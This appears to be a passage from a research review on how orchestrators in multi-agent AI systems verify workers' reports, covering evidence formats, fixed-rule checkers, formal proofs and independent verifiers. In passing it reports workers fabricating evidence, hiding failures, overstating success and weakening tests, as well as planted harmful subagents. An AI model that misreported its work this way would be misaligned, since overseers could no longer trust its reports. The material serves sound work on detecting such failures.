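Unlike the next agent in a pipeline, an orchestrator usually receives more than one report, so it may notice when two workers give different figures for the same thing. It also wrote the assignment and can go back to the worker. The reports it receives tend to pass through only one or two handoffs, so a survival rate over three handoffs may overstate the loss.

Pipeline results can also make hierarchies look more reliable than they are. A single worker often looks up the figures, does the calculations and writes the prose before it reports, so an error can pass through three of Singh and Pawar's four states within one trace. The orchestrator may first see the error as a claim such as "costs rose because of supply chain disruptions". A gate at the handoff could then check the raw number only if the worker had to include it in the report. Comparing reports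 doesn't help if only one worker covered the subject.

Neither experiment tested a false figure in the orchestrator's own instructions, which could reach every worker at once.

### Five ways to organize a team

The largest comparison of team structures here, by Kim and colleagues, covers 260 combinations of model, task and design. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on web research, financial analysis, office work, software repairs, command-line jobs and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. One model was no longer available for the software and command-line tasks. Each design had the same tools and roughly the same total budget, so each worker in a team could do less reasoning than an agent working alone.

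| Design | How it works | Average success rate | "Trace-level" factor |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6 percent | 1.0 |
| Independent | Workers never communicate, and a combiner joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0 percent | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Workers discuss the task with each other until they agree | 47.7 percent | 7.8 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns work and checks the results over several rounds | 46.3 percent | 4.4 |
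| Hybrid | An orchestrator assigns work, and workers can also talk to each other | 45.2 percent | 5.1 |

The 17.2 and 4.4 figures can't be ratios of task failure rates, though they look like error amplification. The single agent failed 53.4 percent of the time, and 17.2 times that is more than 900 percent.

They measure extra work from failed coordination, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the traces. The current version of the paper gives error amplification separately, as a "task-level" factor. The average success rates in the table imply a factor of 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for centralized ones.

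Even with this definition, the 17.2 is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for independent workers, which don't coordinate, and these workers took only 58 percent more turns than a single agent. The main text has no formula showing how these results lead to a factor of 17.2, and in parts of it the researchers still describe the factor as mistakes that cascade into the final output. In their statistical model, the factor had no clear effect on success by itself once they controlled for other features of the team. It is therefore a poor basis for claims about how many errors reach users, and the theoretical bound on amplification doesn't predict it either.

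Error amplification on separate tasks is more informative. The last column below gives it for centralized teams.

| Task | Single agent succeeded | Centralized team succeeded | Error amplification |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9 percent | 63.1 percent | 0.57 |
| Web research | 31.8 percent | 31.9 percent | 1.00 |
| Office work | 62.9 percent | 62.1 percent | 1.02 |
| Software repairs | 52.2 percent | 50.6 percent | 1.03 |
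| Command-line jobs | 34.4 percent | 27.8 percent | 1.10 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 percent | 28.2 percent | 1.66 |

An orchestrator nearly halved the failures in financial analysis, where one worker could read the news while others studied filings and operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before it. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. The centralized team assigned one worker to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it used up its budget on messages. The small differences in the middle of the table mean little, particularly for software and command-line work, which had only 20 tasks per combination.

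The study also found that designs with a check on the workers' output averaged 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams averaged 4.6 percent more. Centralized teams improved most on one type of omission, failing to use information that an agent had already established. The rate was 16 to 25 percent for single agents and 8 percent for centralized teams, so an orchestrator can restore some of what workers overlook.

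In a smaller test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models. For all three companies' models, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse. Money may therefore be better spent on the workers that write the reports than on the orchestrator that reads them, though the test covered only one kind of task and its weakest models were far behind today's.

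### A confident forecast from thin evidence

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, from May 2026, compared five team structures using only one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each team estimated the probability of a "yes" outcome for 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The agents could see the market's prices but couldn't search the web.

One question was whether the Buffalo Bills would win a football game by more than 7.5 points. The market probability was about 50 percent. Four of the teams had no further information and also answered 50 percent. The fifth was a pipeline in which one agent researched the question, a second analyzed the research and a third made the forecast. It answered 25 percent, and the Bills did win by more than 7.5 points.

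This is the pipeline mentioned earlier as an example of missing verification. The researchers blame its structure, which they think made the third agent commit once the first two had written any analysis. In the experiments on lost hedges, a handoff removed uncertainty that an earlier agent had stated. Here, the third agent seems to have treated the mere existence of an earlier report as evidence.

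The researchers picked this question and two others because the teams disagreed so much on them, and it doesn't show that pipelines are generally overconfident. The pipeline had the best *Brier score* of the five teams, at 0.153. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The orchestrator with three specialists scored 0.162, and a simple average of three independent agents scored 0.159. None of the differences between teams was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

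The researchers had predicted that an orchestrator would give well-calibrated forecasts, because it makes a final adjustment. Its calibration was among the worst of the five, although 100 questions are too few to measure this precisely. The orchestrator also cost about three times as much as averaging independent answers, with no visible gain.

Discussion caused a different error on a question about oil prices, where the outcome was "yes". Three teams put the chance of "yes" between 55 and 85 percent, but the two teams whose members exchanged views over several rounds settled on 12 and 15 percent.

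### When a label counts for more than the evidence

Orchestrators can also see which model a subagent supposedly runs on. In September, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information affects whose report an orchestrator follows (*Trust the Brand, Lose Control*). In each of 1,890 tasks, one of four subagents had a harmful or careless goal, while the other three served the user. The researchers could change a subagent's displayed identity without changing the model behind it. They ran the tasks on 16 combinations of orchestrator model and agent software.

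Misleading labels strongly affected which subagents the orchestrator consulted. One kind of misleading label nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response. The effect was smaller once contradicting evidence had arrived, but a misleading label still raised the rate of adopting a response by about 12 percentage points. The label may not explain the whole effect, because the mix of underlying models changed along with the label in the examples that Mao and colleagues describe in detail.

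Labels only partly explain why orchestrators trust the wrong report. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72 percent of cases on average, with a range of 48 to 100 percent across systems. These rates include tasks with accurate labels. Experiments that plant a bad subagent, like those that plant a number, can show how far bad advice gets through the system but not how often ordinary subagents give it.

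Asking more subagents helped only partly. When the orchestrator had to consult all four and at least one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84 percent of tasks but determined the outcome in 25 percent. In about half of the tasks where it consulted all four, no response contradicted another. The software also affected whether the orchestrator could see a safer response, which was visible in 66 percent of tasks with one program but only 20 percent with another, even when the second had started every subagent the orchestrator asked for.

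When a contradiction did arrive, the risk spread in 13 percent of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before any agent had acted. If it changed course afterwards, the risk spread in 57 percent, because the changes already made remained in place.

Mao and colleagues hid the labels from one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3, in three agent programs. This improved 20 of 24 measurements, although harmful outcomes became slightly more common in two of the programs. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine made harmful outcomes more common in all three, perhaps because it gave the orchestrator another reason to trust the labels instead of checking the advice.

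## Trials of reports that carry their evidence

An orchestrator that reads "all 212 tests pass" can believe the report or run the tests again, but rerunning them loses much of the benefit of delegating. If the report includes evidence such as quotations or logs, the orchestrator can check that instead, with far less effort than the original work took.

Workers can invent evidence as easily as findings. The Tarnbox documentation worker, for example, gave the address of a page that didn't exist. How much to trust evidence depends on who produced it and whether a quick check would expose a fake. This table lists kinds of evidence from hardest to easiest to fake.

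| Evidence | How a worker could still mislead | What it costs to check |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A formal proof that a computer checks | Prove an easier statement than the one claimed | Seconds to hours of computer time, plus reading the statement |
| A test that the orchestrator's software reruns | Weaken the test, or write code that only satisfies the test | As long as the test takes |
| A command and its output, copied by software from the trace | Run a command that looks relevant but isn't | Almost nothing |
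| A quotation with its address | Invent it, which a text search exposes, or quote out of context, which it doesn't | One page to open, plus judging whether the passage supports the claim |
| Output that the worker pasted into its report | Type it | Little, but it proves nothing without the trace |
| A stated confidence, such as 0.9 | Write any number | Impossible for a single claim |

Evidence from a trace is unreliable if the trace has been altered, so some systems protect the trace against tampering. *Soei* (2026) stores each logged event with a hash, a code computed from that event and the previous hash. Changing one event breaks every later hash, and the prototype can check about 126,000 events a second. The hashes expose later tampering, but they don't show that a logged command supports the worker's claim.

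### One report in two forms

Suppose the Tarnbox test worker had been vague instead of plainly wrong:

> The test suite passes on Tarnbox 4. A few tests couldn't run because of a database problem.

The same result as a structured record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| :- | :- |
| Claim | 31 of the project's 212 tests pass on Tarnbox 4. |
| Evidence | Trace, lines 410–452: "31 passed, 181 errors" |
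| Method | Ran the full test command once, on a fresh copy of the project |
| Gaps | 181 tests need a database that would not start. They include every test that opens saved files. |
| Status | Unresolved. Don't treat the upgrade as tested until the other 181 tests have run. |

The record now has 181 instead of "a few". A program can open those lines of the trace and compare the numbers before the orchestrator reads anything. The status line includes an instruction for handling the gap, because the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored a missing requirement unless the handoff also included an instruction to stop. The record also needs a place to report failure, because Guo and colleagues' agents hid more failures when they had to answer in a strict format.

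The format doesn't prevent a worker from reporting falsely. The worker could write 212 in the claim field and "none" under gaps even if its work was incomplete. Software could list some of the gaps instead, for example by comparing the files the worker opened with the files it had to read.

### Asking workers to supply the evidence

Deng and colleagues use a similar record in HTN-Orchestrate, which divides a question into a tree of subtasks and gives each one its own orchestrator. A worker must report its finding, sources, confidence and any conflicts between sources, and mark each condition in the question as supported, contradicted or unresolved. Each subtask returns a summary with references to the evidence and a note of whether the subtask was resolved. If the whole plan fails, the system extracts facts to use in a new one, and each fact must come with a verbatim quotation and its source.

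With the same underlying model, HTN-Orchestrate correctly answered 89.7 percent of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 87.3 percent for a simpler team and 73.9 percent for a single agent. These gains come from the system as a whole, and Deng and colleagues didn't test a version that lacked only the evidence. The closest comparison removed the step that builds a new plan, which also removed the quotation rule and the system's second attempt. Correct answers fell from 184 to 179 out of 200, a difference that could easily be luck. The evidence rules are sensible, but the researchers didn't measure their separate benefit or test whether the quotations supported the facts.

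Evidence also takes up context, which delegation was meant to save. In the earlier example of ten workers, the reports totaled 15,000 tokens. If each report makes ten claims and each claim needs 80 tokens of evidence, the total rises to 23,000, still far less than the full traces that some aggregators read. HTN-Orchestrate limits context use by capping the summaries passed to a later subtask at 24,000 characters, roughly 6,000 tokens, and storing a reference to each full result. A reference takes up few tokens but helps only if something opens it.

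### Linking claims to the trace

Another program can find the evidence after the work is done. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs beside an agent, copies its trace and turns it into a map for a human reviewer. Ordinary code first separates the trace into messages, commands and results. A model then groups these into pieces of work and joins them with labeled links such as "uses", "produces" and "supports". The reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original records.

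In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a programming library for analyzing networks. After the function passed its tests, the agent looked up how similar functions handle missing points in the network, added a safeguard and ran a second test. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run, while the map showed which test covered which behavior. A reviewer needs that detail to catch overstated success, the most common fault in Yang and colleagues' coding sessions.

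The paper offers only two demonstrations and doesn't measure whether the map makes reviewers faster or more accurate. A model draws the map's links, so the map can show support that doesn't exist. Kim, Miao and Liu acknowledge this and keep the original records visible. An orchestrator that trusted the links without opening the records would be relying on another unchecked report.

### Fixed rules at each handoff

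Maat, the program behind the false alarms described earlier, takes its rules from a written contract that lists requirements such as price limits, required fields and approved identities. It checks records against these rules without using a model, and a false value that breaks none of them still gets through. In a demonstration by Elina, a pricing agent applied a 40 percent discount where the contract allowed 10 percent. The record was complete and its arithmetic was right, so a check of its form alone would have passed it. Maat rejected it before the invoice agent could use it. In an insurance test, Maat stopped a payout of €1,310 where the policy allowed €810.

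Elina ran 522 trials of six simulated workflows, all with Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted errors in the data. In a comparison limited to runs that Maat let finish or stopped for a real defect, Maat raised average scores by 7.7 to 29.1 percent in five workflows and by 0.8 percent in software development, where agents often reread the original specification anyway. This comparison overstates Maat's benefit because it leaves out false alarms, which are so numerous that including them turns the gain into a loss in four workflows. It also gives a full score to a run that Maat stopped for a real defect, although the user got no finished work.

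Elina read through all 94 cases in which Maat stopped a run:

| Why Maat stopped the run | Runs |
| :- | :- |
| A planted error | 45 |
| A real error that nobody had planted | 13 |
| An agent rightly said that it couldn't determine a payout | 1 |
| A false alarm | 35 |

In 22 of the false alarms, the agents had attached provenance to individual entries, but Maat checked for it only at the top of the record. In eight more, Maat treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient with no known allergies, as missing information. Most false alarms therefore came from how the agents had recorded good information. A record format has to let a worker distinguish "looked and found none" from "didn't look", and the checking program has to handle the two cases differently.

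Elina has since fixed these faults and tested the fixes on saved outputs, but has not reported new live runs. Elina's company develops Maat and keeps part of it secret, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results.

### Evidence that the worker never handles

A worker has little chance to invent evidence if other software collects it. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* with EvidenceNet, a system for agents that configure computer networks. Each agent controls and can observe only one router. An agent may truthfully report that its router accepted a command even though the network as a whole doesn't work.

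A *completion contract* lists every observation needed to show that the job is done. If two routers must recognize each other as neighbors, the contract requires an observation from each. Once the agents have made their changes, trusted software runs the listed queries. A *broker*, also trusted software, records each result with its source, command, full output, time and current *epoch*, a counter that rises whenever a configuration command succeeds. Agents can't create or edit these records.

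EvidenceNet accepts the job as complete only if $A$ is true:

$$A = C \land X \land V \land \bigwedge_{o}\,(B_o \land F_o \land Q_o \land S_o)$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and". $C$ requires every listed observation, $X$ requires related observations to be consistent, and $V$ is overall approval by a model that reads the evidence. For each observation $o$, the record must come from the right source and command ($B_o$), no configuration may have changed since ($F_o$), the output must meet a stated condition ($Q_o$), and the model must classify the observation as supporting the claim ($S_o$). The model can block acceptance but can't override a failed rule.

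The researchers first replayed 45 sets of configuration commands, 32 of which produced a working network. EvidenceNet accepted exactly those 32. A method given only the commands and their immediate results accepted none of the 45. EvidenceNet's measured advantage was therefore only in recognizing real successes, because the other method made no false acceptances.

The next test tampered with the evidence. The comparison method judged only whether the content of the evidence looked satisfactory.

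| Evidence | Did the network work? | Accepted on content alone | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Valid | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Another record substituted | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault occurred | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The nine cases of outdated evidence are the clearest gain, because accepting that evidence meant declaring a broken network finished. In the 18 cases with a wrong source or a substituted record, the network worked, and EvidenceNet rejected a correct result for lack of acceptable evidence. A real system would then have to collect the evidence again. Each row repeats three jobs three times, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of cases.

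EvidenceNet made the same decisions in this test without its model verifier. Zhang and colleagues then looked for defects that a model might catch and the rules would miss. They altered 24 sets of evidence, for example by adding a later observation that contradicted an earlier one, or by presenting a monitoring summary as a router's own output. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 on each of three attempts. A program with rules for these defects rejected all 24, but rules catch only the defects that someone has anticipated. So a model verifier can accept real evidence that doesn't support its claim, though stronger models might do better.

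EvidenceNet also depends on an honest broker and honest routers. A digital signature could prove which router issued a record, but not that the record was accurate. If the contract omits a requirement, EvidenceNet can accept a job that doesn't meet it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team checked the proof. This run came before the 1,000-agent run that Martin describes.

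The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could prove a large statement by assuming several smaller ones, which other agents then had to prove. Lean checked that the large statement followed from the smaller ones. An agent that used another agent's result needed to read only the statement, not the proof, which might run to thousands of lines. This largely removes the objection about context, because the agents don't have to read the evidence that Lean checks.

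The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 5 percent, so even a very careful reviewer would not be reliable enough.

The agents' own reviews were less reliable than that. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (an intermediate statement), and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Such mistakes waste effort, but Lean won't accept a proof of a false final theorem unless Lean itself has a fault.

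Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, so more checking was needed after the platform marked them "Proved". About 25 minutes after the last proof, an agent advised the project's readers to say "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled every theorem and built the whole proof as one project. That build would have failed if any step was missing or relied on an assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written version of Lean's core checking program also accepted the proof.

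None of these programs can check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. A flawless proof could still establish something trivial because of an odd definition, so people wrote the one-line statement of the goal themselves. A tool called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file, which depends only on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Someone still has to read that statement and trust Mathlib's definitions, but this is far easier than reading 13 million lines of proof.

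In the later run, the researchers gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones). Fixing the statements in advance stops a worker from substituting an easier one, provided the grader compares the proved statement with the original. It also means that people have to write and check more beforehand. Martin and colleagues had a head start that few projects have, because they could supply the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run.

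Checking the proof took much less work than finding it, but a clean build of the first proof still takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. The published files are also nearly unreadable as mathematics, and Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand.

Even here, a report could overclaim. The proof contains results named after well-known theorems by Ribet, Mazur and others, but only in the restricted forms it needs. The project's documentation includes a warning against citing them as the general theorems. If a worker reported "Ribet's theorem is proved" and attached the file, the file would pass every check but wouldn't support the claim.

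## Trials of checking workers' results before using them

Evidence in a report helps only if something reads it and draws the right conclusion. The worker can do this before it reports. Afterwards, the orchestrator can do it, or have a separate model or a fixed program do it. These checkers have access to different material, so they tend to miss different errors.

| Checker | What it has access to | What it easily misses |
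| :- | :- | :- |
| The worker | Its own trace, files and tools | Its own misreading of the task, or a mistake in the assignment |
| The orchestrator | The user's request and the reports, and the traces if it opens them | Whatever the reports leave out |
| A separate model | Whatever the system gives it | Mistakes it would have made itself |
| A fixed program | The files or fields that its programmer chose | Anything the programmer didn't anticipate |

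Wang and colleagues examined 44 runs with incorrect verification, the MAST mode in which a check leads to the wrong conclusion, and traced each error to its origin. Sixteen began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a faulty assignment. A checker could expose a fabrication by looking for the claim's source. It would need the user's original request to notice a faulty assignment, and a worker usually doesn't have that request.

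Verifiers with a separate role still miss many errors. In *TeamBench* (2026), which splits work among a planner, an executor and a verifier, the verifiers accepted 49.4 percent of the wrong results they gave a verdict on. The paper's figures imply that they accepted 384 wrong results, rejected 393 and gave no verdict on another 942. Some verifiers edited the work instead of judging it, which made results worse on tasks that a single agent already did well.

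Fixed programs can also contain mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official graders of several benchmarks by submitting answers designed to expose faults. In Agents' Last Exam, the grading programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In MCP-Atlas, where a model did the grading, 72 of 500 tasks received different verdicts on identical input. These figures count faulty graders, and ordinary answers may trigger the faults much less often.

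### When a worker says it checked its own work

Luo and colleagues measured how well a worker's own checks indicate whether its solution is right. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. Three models, one of them also among the ten, read each trace, found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded what its next checks showed. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader, so they knew whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

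| What happened | Out of | Average |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The agent attempted a check | All complete solutions | 99.5 percent |
| The check exposed an error | Wrong solutions | 61.4 percent |
| The check found no error | Right solutions | 90.3 percent |
| The solution really was wrong | Solutions in which the check reported an error | 92.7 percent |
| The solution really was right | Solutions in which the check found no error | 51.5 percent |
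| The agent ended with a right solution | Wrong solutions whose error the check exposed | 49.4 percent |

Nearly every agent checked its work, so the statement "I verified the result" barely distinguishes good work from bad. A check that finds no error is somewhat informative, because right solutions passed 90 percent of the time and wrong ones about 39 percent. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 2.3. If a worker with the same pass rates were right 90 percent of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a given solution is right to about 95 percent.

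An orchestrator can trust a worker much more if it reports a failed check. If the worker also says it fixed the error, the orchestrator should still test the new version, since only about half of the exposed errors ended in a correct solution. Checking was still worth the effort, as the share of correct solutions rose from 32 to 57 percent by the end of the runs.

Stronger models didn't catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 exposed 50 percent of its wrong solutions with its checks, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B exposed 70 percent. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75 percent of the errors it exposed, compared with 24 percent for Qwen. Solutions that passed GPT-5.5's checks were also correct more often, 64 percent of the time compared with 30 percent for Qwen, because more of GPT-5.5's solutions were correct before checking.

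These averages include very narrow checks, such as confirming that a file exists, so an orchestrator should ask what the worker checked. A compiler accepting a finished proof, as happened in one of the traces, is far better evidence than a list of files. The labels also contain some errors. The three labeling models were right 77 to 87 percent of the time on 20 runs that people had reviewed.

Training can improve these checks. Luo and colleagues had smaller models produce complete solutions, then had a stronger model check and repair them. Training Qwen3.5-27B on the stronger model's part of these runs raised its success rate from 46 to 63 percent. Training it on runs the stronger model did from the start raised the rate only to 55 percent.

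### What checking added to a commercial system

Dastidar tested a check that relies partly on ordinary software. Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, has Claude Opus 4.6 edit a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet program LibreOffice then recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for the job compares the resulting values with what the user asked for. If the small model flags a problem, Claude tries to fix it and the small model repeats the comparison.

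This loop ran 397 times on a benchmark of 400 spreadsheet tasks. It flagged 8 of the 40 wrong spreadsheets (20 percent), and Claude repaired 6 of those 8 (75 percent). The loop flagged none of the 357 correct ones, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1 percent.

| System | Tasks solved |
| :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt | 80.25 percent |
| With Leni's prompts and scaffolding (the software around the model) | 89.75 percent |
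| With the checking loop as well | 91.25 percent |

Checking therefore added 1.5 of the 11 percentage points, and prompts and scaffolding added the other 9.5. The small specialist model works inside the loop, so the table doesn't show its contribution separately. When Dastidar gave the specialist's job to Claude, which had written the spreadsheets, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. With so few tasks, this could be luck. Nobody tried a general model that hadn't written the spreadsheets, so the specialist's advantage could come from its training or from its independence.

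On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, most of the gain again came from the system's structure. Dividing the work between a planner and executors raised the score from about 60 to 70 percent, and adding a specialist model to choose which model should do each step raised it to about 74. Checking and replanning raised it to 75.2. The figures of 60, 70 and 74 percent are rough internal estimates. Dastidar founded the company that makes Leni. The 80.25 percent baseline on spreadsheets comes from a public leaderboard, not from a run in Leni's own setup.

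Leni's loop caught a much smaller share of errors than the terminal agents did, but 92 percent of the spreadsheets it passed were right because 90 percent were right before the check. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of checking from the initial accuracy with a measure they call *verifier gain*, the share of accepted results that are right minus the share of all results that were right before checking. Verifier gain was about 20 percentage points for the terminal agents' checks and about 2 for Leni's loop.

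The recalculated values were exact, but a model still had to judge them, and it missed 32 errors. Dastidar expects a program could have caught many of these, but has not yet sorted them by cause. If Claude wrote a formula for the wrong question, recalculating it would produce the same wrong answer.

### Checks that share the worker's mistake

A checker that relies on the same broken tool, source or model as the worker can approve the same mistake. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that tools returned to data-analysis agents but left the underlying tables intact. For example, an agent that asked which store had the highest revenue might receive the right amount with the wrong store's name. The altered results lowered the success rates of three agent systems by 26 to 39 percentage points across 118 tasks.

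A second attempt often helped when the tool gave only one false result, even if agents weren't told to check anything. When the tool kept giving false results, agents could check their answer and still get it wrong. An orchestrator that reruns a worker's command has the same problem, because a persistent fault will produce the same wrong number again. Reading the original table by a different method is a better test.

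Agents may also fail to use a good check when it is optional. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 one false tool result on each of 31 math problems. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 72 percent for Haiku and 81 percent for Sonnet. When the software made the agents reconsider before submitting, accuracy returned to 100 percent for both. When they could choose to ask an independent reviewer, they did so in only 7 of 54 runs, and accuracy stayed around 80 percent.

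The forced check might work less well in other settings. Here the fault occurred only once, so the agents that repeated the call got the true result, and the problems were easy enough to solve without tools. Still, the low use of the reviewer is a reason for the orchestrator's software to trigger important checks itself.

A mistaken premise can mislead a checker even if every tool works. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that misunderstands a request, then writes both a program and its tests from that misunderstanding. The tests pass because they contain the same mistake. A separate tester helps only if it works from the original request and does not pick up the misunderstanding from the first agent's code, explanation or tests.

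Sharing a model creates a similar risk. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after adjustments for how lenient each judge was and how easily judges accepted each model's errors. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which one instance of a model handed work to another. In 90 percent of the missions where either instance failed, both did. Changing the model reduced this association, but changing only the vendor did not.

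Repeating a check can't remove errors that the verifier always accepts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives this limit mathematically. Suppose a verifier always accepts 30 percent of a worker's errors and has a 20 percent chance of accepting any other error on each check. One check lets 44 percent of errors through ($0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2$), two let through 33 percent, and three let through 31 percent. No number of checks will bring the figure below 30 percent. The paper also recommends testing a verifier on the worker's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss these.

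### A different model as the checker

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviewers from the same and different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewers in the main comparison saw only the finished work.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
| :- | :- |
| Both by Claude Opus 4.6, in new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7 percent) |
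| One by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7 percent) |

Other combinations of runs gave lower totals, but mixed pairs still found more of the errors (45 to 57 percent) than pairs of Claude reviews did (30 to 43 percent).

The mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to find the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, while independent reviewers would have had about 24 in common.

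Both models missed 65 of the 150 planted errors, and about 70 percent of their findings didn't match a planted error. Some of those findings may be real defects that nobody planted, but an orchestrator would have to spend time working out which. The comparison relies on a program that matched findings to errors mostly by line number and keywords, and on records of Claude's reviews that Song couldn't check against the original output.

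Lu and colleagues tested checking more broadly, with 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The more a checker's own answers resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Self-checks may have added little partly because some models already check their work while solving. The two most capable families did so in 96 and 73 percent of their answers.

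The gains were also larger for logic puzzles and math than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. The models in this study had no tools. A checker of factual reports may therefore benefit more from access to the source than from being a different model.

A check by the same model that did the work can be worthwhile if the checker has new evidence. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), such a checker has an advantage if it can compare several competing answers, look up a source for one specific claim, or follow a list of past mistakes. It can also focus on a claim that was only one detail of the worker's larger job.

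### How to spend a checking budget

Some checks take so little work that an orchestrator can run them on every report, such as comparing the number of tests in a report with the number in the trace. Whether to run a more demanding check depends on how much harm it would prevent. If a claim is false with probability $e$, the check catches a fraction $c$ of false claims, and a false claim would do harm $L$, the check prevents harm of $ecL$ on average. Leaving aside false alarms, the check is worth running if the work it takes is a smaller loss than $ecL$.

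A check's catch rate can fall when the tools it depends on degrade. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a pipeline whose tools sometimes stop working properly. The pipeline's controller can't observe this directly, but receives a noisy warning signal. It can skip the check, run a cheap test that depends on those tools, use an independent reviewer at twice the test's cost, or use the most reliable check at about four times the test's cost. When the tools degrade, the cheap test loses 80 percent of its catch rate.

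In the main example, the best policy is to use the cheap test until the chance that the tools are degraded reaches about 35 percent, then switch to the most reliable check. This left about 14 percent of outputs wrong, compared with 18 percent for the best fixed mix of checks at the same average cost. The policy had no advantage when the warning signal carried no information. These results come from a simulation that used invented costs and error rates and no language model. They support running an independent check after an unexpected mismatch, but the 35 percent threshold applies only to this example.

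In a long chain of steps, the orchestrator also has to decide how often to check. Zhao and colleagues, whose test on GPT-6 Astra favored a check every four steps, derive the cost of checking every $k$ steps. If a check fails, the agent goes back to the last checked point. For $n$ steps with error rate $e$, and a perfect check that costs as much as $v$ steps, the expected cost is

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k} \cdot \frac{k + v}{(1 - e)^k}$$

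Checking a task of $n$ steps every $k$ steps divides it into $n/k$ segments. Each attempt at a segment takes $k + v$ units of work, where $v$ is the work of one check, and succeeds with probability $(1 - e)^k$, where $e$ is the error rate per step. More frequent checks add more checking work but reduce the work lost to an error. At GPT-6 Astra's error rate, the tested interval that required the least work was 4 steps when a check took as much work as one step, 8 when it took as much as four, and 16 when it took as much as sixteen. But if the work of a check rises in proportion to the work it covers, checking every step is best.

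Random checks are useful for finding out how reliable a worker is. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing companies that run AI models, includes a formula for how many are needed. If a share $a$ of claims is false and a check catches false claims at rate $c$, the number of checks that leaves only a probability $\eta$ of catching nothing is

$$N = \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1 - ac)}$$

If 10 percent of a worker's claims are false and a check catches 60 percent of false claims, 49 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The number of checks needed is about the same whether the worker has made a thousand claims or a million.

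A few random checks do little to protect any single answer. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) defines a scheme in which the receiver audits each report with a set probability, and each audit checks a fixed number of randomly chosen kinds of claim. If the receiver audits half of all reports and checks two of ten kinds, a particular false claim has a 10 percent chance of being checked.

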